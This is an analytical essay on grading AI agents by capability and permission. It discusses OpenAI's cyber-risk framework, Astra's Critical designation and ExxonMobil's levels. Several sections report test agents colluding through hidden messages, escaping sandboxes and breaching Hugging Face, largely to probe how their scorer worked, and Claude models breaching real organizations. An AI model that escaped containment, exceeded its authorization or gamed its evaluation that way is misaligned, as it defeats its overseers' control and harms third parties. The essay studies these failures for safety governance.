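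The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. Its cybersecurity entry uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But the April 2025 essay, written by a critic of OpenAI, had already called it unclear whether the safeguards depended on autonomy. That makes the ambiguity more believable, but OpenAI had ten months to fix the text before relying on it, so the ambiguity is also harder to excuse.

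The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies while it worked on better ones.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the misalignment requirement by showing a lack of autonomous capability, which is one of the arguments the framework allows. But the intended evidence for that argument is tests showing that the model *cannot* act autonomously. So on the critics' reading the safeguards apply until OpenAI shows that the model lacks the ability, while on OpenAI's reading they apply only once testing shows that the model has it.

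The two rules give the same answer when the tests are good, but when the tests are only proxies, the choice of rule can decide whether the safeguards apply. OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex might be dangerously capable at hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. Assuming a capability is present until it is ruled out seems better in both cases. The developer builds the model, runs the tests and profits from the release, so it is in the best position to produce the missing evidence and should have to apply the safeguards when it can't.

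In July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project raised the matter again. He told Nolan in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". That was a strong reason to ask about OpenAI's safeguards in July, but models other than GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack, so it doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

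Johnston also thought a plain reading of the framework put those models at Critical. But he pointed out that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was uncertain whether the ones in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this.

### Astra's route to Critical

OpenAI did apply the Critical label to its next major model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

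OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever the model ran as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt anything risky.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributed the wider slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitored.

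OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built the newer set of 20 V8 flaws. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full administrator control.

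This is strong evidence of capability, and it matches the definition's requirement of finding unknown flaws in hardened software. But the definition also specifies "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes only a few targets. The company had to judge whether the evidence from those targets extended to "many", and it judged cautiously.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, only 27 days after the company said it could not rule out Critical. The public got a restricted version, while a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also extended its monitoring for misaligned actions to customers' use of the model. Axios'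 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

Propensity played a large part in Astra's release but did not affect its level. OpenAI used Astra's clean record in the planted-target tests to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. If Astra had attacked those targets in every test, it would still have been rated Critical, but OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for releasing it.

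It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard of protection. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation. OpenAI could argue that its August controls amounted to such a standard, but version 2 of the framework doesn't contain one to compare them with. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

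### The promised rewrite

In the same post of 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023. It is unclear who is doing the work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the framework in July. But according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company says the team still exists.

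No new version appears to have come out by the start of December 2026. OpenAI's 29 October update was to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and does not set danger levels, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

OpenAI's practice now gives propensity a larger role than its framework does. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. While that evidence is still weak, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it gives alignment more weight as the model gains access to more of the world. Propensity therefore affects whether a model may move to wider use, although OpenAI has not said that it will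 affect whether a model counts as High or Critical.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that every AI company prove it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set limit of capability. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the critics wanted in February, but it leaves open who would enforce the rule.

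## The case for two grades, one for ability and one for permission

An engineer and an evaluator can give the same boiler agent different grades and both be right, because the engineer is grading what the agent has permission to do and the evaluator is grading what it is able to do. Some researchers therefore argue for recording both grades, since a single one doesn't show whether the problem is ability or permission. Suppose one agent is barely competent but controls a gas valve, while another is excellent at hacking but has no network connection. A single grade might put both in the middle, even though the first should lose the valve or go through far more testing, and the second mainly needs someone to make sure it stays disconnected.

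Employers already separate ability from permission. A junior accountant may be able to send a large payment but still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, start from this kind of comparison in *Separating Capability from Permission* and apply it to AI agents there.

### Capability and permission levels at ExxonMobil

The two-grade system gives each agent a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do and an allowed level from A1 to A5 for what the company lets it do.

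| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one local task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people do everything else |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes a task that a person defines | Carries out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Works out the steps to a goal and coordinates several tools | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
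| 5 | Monitors itself, adapts and can run a whole operation | Makes and carries out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability. Its permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level. They consider how much damage the agent could do, whether someone could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is still too high at A1, the company should not deploy the agent, and the developers have to redesign it.

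Reversibility matters most at A3, where a person must approve the agent's actions, the actions must be reversible, or there must be some other way to limit the damage. A coding agent's changes are reversible if it saves them to a system that keeps the old versions, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant are not, because nobody can undo a reaction.

One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends the request to one sub-agent that locates the gaps and another that reads the logs to find the cause. A third sub-agent then starts a job that fills in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together they turn a goal into a series of steps and carry them out.

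The company runs this system at A3, one level below its ceiling. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on or waste a lot of computing power, so a person approves the consequential actions and can step in. The software also limits how many times an agent can repeat a step, passes the user's identity to each tool, and keeps a log that nobody can alter. The company could switch the system to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without reassessing its capability.

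A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, but it runs at A2 and only gives advice. Its conclusions are hard to check against known facts, and if it recommends the wrong size of equipment, the mistake is permanent once the equipment is down the well.

These examples show that a company can use the scheme, but not that the scheme prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues assign the levels by describing each system and report no test results. They left benchmarks out of the definitions so that the levels would not go out of date as models improve, but this leaves no score that an agent must reach to count as C4. Reviewers may well disagree about an agent's level, as Cihon and colleagues' raters did about what actions an agent could take. The case for A3 also rests partly on the repairs being reversible, but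 Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair could silently introduce errors, which people can't reverse until they notice them.

The ceiling also works poorly for simple devices. A thermostat can hardly reason, so it would be graded C1 and allowed to act only when someone calls it, yet thermostats safely heat houses while everyone is asleep. The ceiling makes more sense for agents with open-ended tasks, where acting alone requires judgement.

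### Why stop at two?

One could record more about an agent than its ability and permission. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents on four dimensions: how far they can act without outside direction (autonomy), how much they can affect the world (efficacy), how complex their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can handle (generality). The paper combines these into an "agentic profile" and works through the examples of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

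A profile can show differences between agents that a single level of autonomy would not. AlphaGo and a Waymo car both choose their own actions, but only the car can physically injure someone. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject but can only produce text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying the same standards to such different agents would create either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

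However, their version of autonomy is a capacity of the agent, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something the designer chooses. All four dimensions therefore describe the agent, and someone still has to decide what it may do. More dimensions also make a scheme harder to use, which matters when lawyers and risk managers take part in reviews, as they do at ExxonMobil. Two grades seem enough for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. A fuller profile is probably more useful for choosing tests, since an agent with high generality needs testing on a much wider range of tasks.

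### A limit on freedom and a minimum for safeguards

Zheng and colleagues' scheme allows a more capable agent more freedom, while OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a more capable model. The two rules limit different things, so an agent can satisfy both.

Let C be an agent's capability level, A its permission level and S the strength of its safeguards. Zheng and colleagues require that

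A ≤ C

while a frontier framework requires that

S ≥ g(C)

where g(C) is the minimum protection for that capability, which never falls as C rises. A very capable agent can therefore have a lot of freedom if it also has strong safeguards. It does not have to have the freedom, because C sets only the most that reviewers may allow.

The rules can still conflict when a safeguard reduces the agent's freedom. If the only adequate protection is having a person approve every consequential step, the agent can't go above A3, however capable it is.

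The two grades also call for different kinds of caution about test results. If testers underestimate an agent's capability, ExxonMobil gives it less freedom than it could handle, which is usually harmless. The same mistake under OpenAI's framework could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Suppose an agent succeeds at a difficult attack on a computer network once in twenty attempts. One success is enough to count it as capable when choosing safeguards, but one in twenty is a terrible record if a company wants the agent to test its network unsupervised. A cautious reviewer would choose safeguards based on the agent's best result and limit its freedom based on its reliable performance.

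OpenAI's staged safety reviews combine ability and permission in a similar way, since a model's access grows with each stage even if its ability does not. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to get past the barriers. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

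A model can be very capable and still fail such a review. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was better than earlier models at persisting with a task through difficulty, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope and authorization. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit somebody set deliberately.

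### Three ways to combine the grades

Even with two grades on record, a project has one budget for checking and has to decide how much to spend. A pair such as C4 and A3 doesn't tell anyone how many tests to run. The project could turn a design grade and a behavioural grade into one assurance grade in at least three ways:

- Stricter grade prevails: the project follows whichever of the two current grades is stricter.
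- Design until contradicted: the project follows the design grade unless a test shows that the documents are wrong. Engineers then correct the documents and grade the agent again.
- Raise only: the project starts from the design grade. A bad test result can make the grade stricter, but a good one can never relax it.

"Stricter grade prevails" and "raise only" produce the same result after the first round of tests. They differ when a later test goes better than an earlier one.

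An invented example is an agent that advises the operator of a gas boiler. According to its documents, it reads the sensors and suggests settings, and the operator can safely ignore it. An explosion could kill someone, and this boiler has no independent gas cut-off. Under the military standard, the agent is in category 4 with catastrophic severity, so its design grade is index 3.

But the agent reads the sensors through a maintenance login that also accepts commands to the gas valve. If the agent opened the valve at the wrong moment, nothing would stop the gas in time. Its real control is therefore category 1, which gives index 1, the strictest.

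| Stage | Stricter grade prevails | Design until contradicted | Raise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers have read the documents, with no tests yet | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| In a simulator with its own valve controls, the agent operates a boiler well | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| In the real set-up, the agent opens the valve through the login | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The developer retrains the agent, and it refuses to open the valve in 300 trials | 3 | 1 | 1 |
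| A technician makes the login read-only, and tests confirm it | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the simulator test, the evaluator gives the agent index 1 because of its skill. Under "design until contradicted", the grade stays at 3, because the documents rule out only the agent's control over the valve, not its skill. That grade would be right if the login really were read-only, and the other two rules would then require unnecessary analysis. But the login isn't read-only, so the grade is wrong until somebody tries it. This rule is therefore safe only if the project has to run the tests that could prove the documents wrong.

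The "stricter grade prevails" rule can fail after an agent is retrained. The evaluator sees 300 refusals and relaxes her grade to 3, while the engineers' grade is still 3 because nobody has corrected the documents. The project then checks the agent less, even though it can still reach the valve. The refusals show only that the agent has become less inclined to open the valve, and a differently worded request might be enough to make it do so.

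"Raise only" has the opposite fault, since it keeps the grade at 1 after the technician has removed the danger. To fix this, the rule could make an exception and let a project start a new record when someone changes the equipment and tests confirm the change. With that exception, and a duty to correct the documents, "raise only" seems the best choice for agents that could cause serious harm. It lets a project earn a more lenient grade by fitting a lock that a technician can check, but not by collecting a few hundred good results. For an agent whose worst possible mistake is misfiling an email, "design until contradicted" takes less work and is probably good enough.

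### Cost, over-grading and gaming

Two grades cost more than one, and the safeguards that follow can cost even more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that stricter security after the Hugging Face attack had caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. ExxonMobil could add its two sets of levels to a review process it had already run for two years, with trained advisers and a dashboard, but a small company would have to build one from scratch.

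But much of the work can be reused. A capability assessment remains useful when a company changes an agent's permissions, as long as the agent stays the same. Some of the most valuable checks are also quick. A technician could find out in an afternoon whether the boiler agent's login accepts commands, and if it doesn't, the project may be able to skip a lot of other testing.

Over-grading is harder to avoid. If engineers and evaluators each grade a harmless agent too strictly 10% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the stricter grade prevails, then the project over-grades the agent whenever either of them is wrong, or 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Testers then give harmless agents time they could have spent on dangerous ones.

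In return, the project misses fewer dangerous agents. If each grader also independently misses 10% of dangerous agents, both miss only 1% of them. Accepting almost twice as many false alarms for a tenth as many misses makes sense when a miss could kill someone, but not when it would only lose an email. Misses fall by less if the two graders tend to miss the same agents, for instance because the evaluator tests only the tools that the documents mention.

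Another objection is that two grades give developers two things to manipulate. A developer could call an agent advisory to get a lenient design grade, or split a C4 system into C3 parts and submit each separately. Zheng and colleagues address the splitting problem by assessing the whole system, because its behaviour comes from the parts working together.

Using capability for both rules also makes cheating harder. A developer that exaggerates an agent's ability so that it gets more freedom would also have to give it stronger safeguards. Understating that ability in order to avoid the safeguards would lower the ceiling on the agent's freedom. This works only if both decisions use the same test records. Otherwise the developer can show impressive results to the people who grant permission and poor ones to the people who set safeguards.

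Whether a set of guidance applies can also depend on an agent's label. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act independently in the physical world, and leaves out business systems and decision aids that do not physically act. The boiler adviser would count as a decision aid according to its own documents, so the guidebook would leave it out even on a military base. Somebody should check what an agent can reach before using its label to decide which guidance to follow.

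### What evidence a combined grade needs

Evaluators need to test the agent as people will use it, with the same tools, logins and operators. A test of the boiler agent in a simulator would never reveal the maintenance login. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) takes this approach to operational testing, which judges whether a system works in realistic use. Testers must test an AI model as part of the complete system, including the people who work with it, and consider whether its behaviour changes when engineers compress it to fit different hardware. One of the measures is how often the system performs unintended tasks, which comes close to measuring propensity.

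The manual also limits developers' access to the test data. Developers may see some of it, but testers keep a separate set that developers never receive. This set includes unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. Keeping it separate makes it harder for a developer to train a system to pass without making it safer.

As issued in December 2024, however, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which the Department planned to add once suitable test procedures had matured. This excludes agents built on large language models. The manual is still a good guide to what the evidence should look like, but it can't be used as is to grade these agents.

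Independent testers also need access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and that Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's work is useful because a behavioural grade can only be as good as the tests behind it.

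The access falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission for a combined grade, because the design half depends on the safeguards working as the documents describe.

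The project can combine the tests and documents in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, and the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a similar method called an "assurance case". For the boiler agent, the argument might be that it can't open the valve because its login is read-only. A technician's test would support this claim, though a single accepted command would refute it. A safety case is easier to challenge than a bare grade because critics can see which claim to dispute.

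Graders have to keep collecting evidence after release, because users will try things that testers did not. Defence testers keep testing a system while it is in service, and OpenAI lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources for assessing risk. An incident can disprove an assumption that seemed sound. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

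New evidence helps only if someone has to act on it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether to update the reports it prepares under European rules on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

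Some evidence needs a much faster response. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models such as Astra picks up a possible problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That may be fast enough for some kinds of misuse, but not for an open gas valve, so the boiler would still need a cut-off.

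For the boiler agent, the project should repeat the grading after any retraining, new tool or login, new kind of task, or serious incident. ExxonMobil's practice of changing an agent's permission without reassessing its capability is reasonable only while none of these has happened, because a new tool can give an agent new abilities. The grade should also expire on a fixed date, because the supplier of the boiler's control system might update the maintenance login so that it accepts commands again, without knowing that an AI agent uses it.

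## Whether design documents describe an agent's real authority

Design-based grading gives an agent a lenient grade when a safeguard is in place to prevent accidents. The safeguard is usually a barrier, such as a sandbox or a gas cut-off, or a person who reviews what the agent does. Feng and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat autonomy as the designer's choice. If the barrier has gaps or the reviewer has stopped reading, the agent has more authority in practice than its documents indicate, and the grade is too lenient.

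### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI meant to test these agents in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each worked in a sandbox without internet access and was supposed to have no contact with the others. The sandbox had one deliberate opening, an internal service from which agents could install software packages. That service had its own internet connection so it could download them.

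OpenAI did not grade the agents by the military standard. An engineer working from this description would probably have put them in category 5, which requires no safety checks, because an agent that can attack only a practice target in a sealed environment controls nothing hazardous. A more careful engineer might have asked what would happen if the agents could use the package service's connection for something else.

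The agents found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

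METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

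Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a working attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online. Either way, they gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the flags were obtained.

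An engineer listing hazards from the task description would have had trouble predicting that the agents would attack a company. Nobody had told them to, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized.

METR also concluded that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. Zheng and colleagues' rule of assessing a whole system instead of its parts is meant for this problem. But reviewers can follow it only if they know which parts belong together, and on paper OpenAI was running thousands of separate tests.

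### Reduced safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and automatic review of actions that customers' agents have, and OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's reasoning did not run on these tests.

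A capability test needs a stronger barrier than a product does, because the barrier is almost the only protection left. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour.

The agents had also been getting past the barrier for weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed.

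| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other, then reached the internet | One team noticed both, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a hacking test | Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
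| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, shut it down and closed the known holes |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again | Had just restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

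OpenAI therefore had evidence in May that the agents were not isolated. It had more on 27 June, when responders discovered that agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. Anyone grading the agents by the rule "design until contradicted" should have taken them out of category 5 after either discovery.

OpenAI concluded that some of its controls had been too weak for the capabilities the models showed. It had chosen those controls to balance security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises organizations to assume that any single control can fail and to use several independent ones. It also blames the models' behaviour, including their persistence on impossible tasks, and is training newer models to stop safely when a task is broken.

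### Three organizations breached through an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had broken into an outside organization's real systems in six of them, affecting three organizations in all. The worst case exposed a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

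Anthropic told these models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models therefore did not have to defeat a barrier, and they used basic techniques on the real systems they found.

Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed, Anthropic revised that judgement. It decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that they had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. But it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. (Claude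 Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).)

For a design grade, this failure is simpler than OpenAI's because the documents described a barrier that didn't exist. The fourth incident dates from January 2026, and neither company discovered the open connection until late July.

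### How people supervise agents in practice

Human review is harder to inspect than a sandbox, because a reviewer can be present without checking what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the best data on what people do. The company used a tool that protects users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions from two sources. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but could see only individual actions in the service that lets other companies build on Claude.

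At that time, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve every action. Among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with the agent acting without asking. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. An engineer who graded the product by its default settings would therefore have recorded a human check that many sessions lacked.

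The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. But the longest stretches grew quickly. In late September 2025, one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that figure had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell a little. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were getting.

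Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and stop it when something looks wrong.

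Requiring fewer approvals can leave oversight as strong as before, or strengthen it. Somebody who has to approve sixty commands in an afternoon may stop reading them. Without those approvals, they can spend the same attention on the two or three moments that matter. Similarly, a driving instructor doesn't approve each turn of the wheel, but she watches the road and has her own brake pedal.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The two rates are averages over groups of users, so the people who turned approval off may not be the ones who interrupt. People who find the agent unreliable may also stop using it long before their 750th session. The reasons for interrupting are not very reassuring either, because none of the five most common was explicitly to stop something dangerous, though some corrections may have prevented harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical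 context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Later figures suggest that the approval step was often weak even when it was switched on. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure doesn't show carelessness by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Testing for carelessness requires an experiment with planted dangerous commands. Anthropic ran one and cites it in support of the feature it was launching, an automated check that replaces most approval requests.

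The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. This makes sense, because a plan is short and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) recommends moving some review from single steps to the plan, because people sometimes tune out repeated requests. But approving a plan protects people only if the agent follows it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had drifted far from their assigned tasks.

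Watching and intervening also works only if people can notice mistakes in time and undo them. Software suits this well, because a programmer can test the code before anyone uses it. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A boiler operator who watches the agent instead of approving its actions would have to notice the open valve before the gas ignites.

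### The Patriot losses of 2003

Armed forces faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both of its crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

On paper, the operators controlled the weapon, but in the Tornado's case the system had classified the plane as a missile flying towards the battery. The operators checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, got no reply, and fired in what they thought was self-defence. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

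The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to question the software's decisions. But in the 2003 Iraq war, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a fast-moving object on the screen was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft.

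The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked the time and independent information to use it well. The present software control categories date from after the war, but they can describe the difference between having authority and being able to use it well. An engineer who knows only that a person must approve each launch might choose category 3. An engineer who also knows that the person has a minute to decide and sees little except the software's own classification should choose category 2, which covers displays that an operator has to act on immediately. For a catastrophic mishap, choosing category 2 instead of 3 changes the index from 2 to 1.

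A design grade can account for weak human control if the documents record how much time the reviewer has and what she can see. The phrase "operator approves" alone doesn't give a grader enough information.

### Was the design at fault or only the way people built it?

Defenders of design-based grading can reply that these were implementation faults, because people built or used a system that differed from the one in the documents. On this view, the remedy is to check the system as built before relying on its grade, as the military standard already requires.

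This reply is very strong for Anthropic's incidents. A technician could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Reading an agent's settings, as Cihon and colleagues did, works fairly well for human review too, because it would reveal that somebody had turned approval off. But the settings can't show whether a person who still clicks "approve" is paying attention. To check that, an inspector would need records of how long people take to approve requests and how often they refuse. She would also need to check again later, since people seem to supervise less closely as they gain experience.

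The reply is only partly right about OpenAI. Checking the system as built would have shown that reasoning monitors were not running on the tests and that many agents shared the same login to the package service. But better handling of the warnings in May and June might have prevented the whole attack.

But OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service, so an inspector comparing the sandbox with its documents would probably have found that they matched. OpenAI then closed the holes it discovered on 5 July, and the agents found new ones within about a day of the tests restarting. As far as anyone knew, the repairs had made the documents accurate again, but the barrier was still too weak.

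### A barrier's strength depends on what it holds

Critics of design-based grading conclude from this that, in general, whether a barrier is adequate depends on how capable the agent behind it is, so an engineer can't determine the control category from the barrier alone. A sandbox that would have made an earlier model harmless can fail to keep a model that is better at hacking off the internet, even if the design documents are the same for both.

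The risk of an escape depends on the number of agents as well as their skill, and a drawing of a single sandbox doesn't show that number. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and 63% with 10,000 (1 − 0.9999^10,000). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and because they shared what they found, one agent's success could let many others out.

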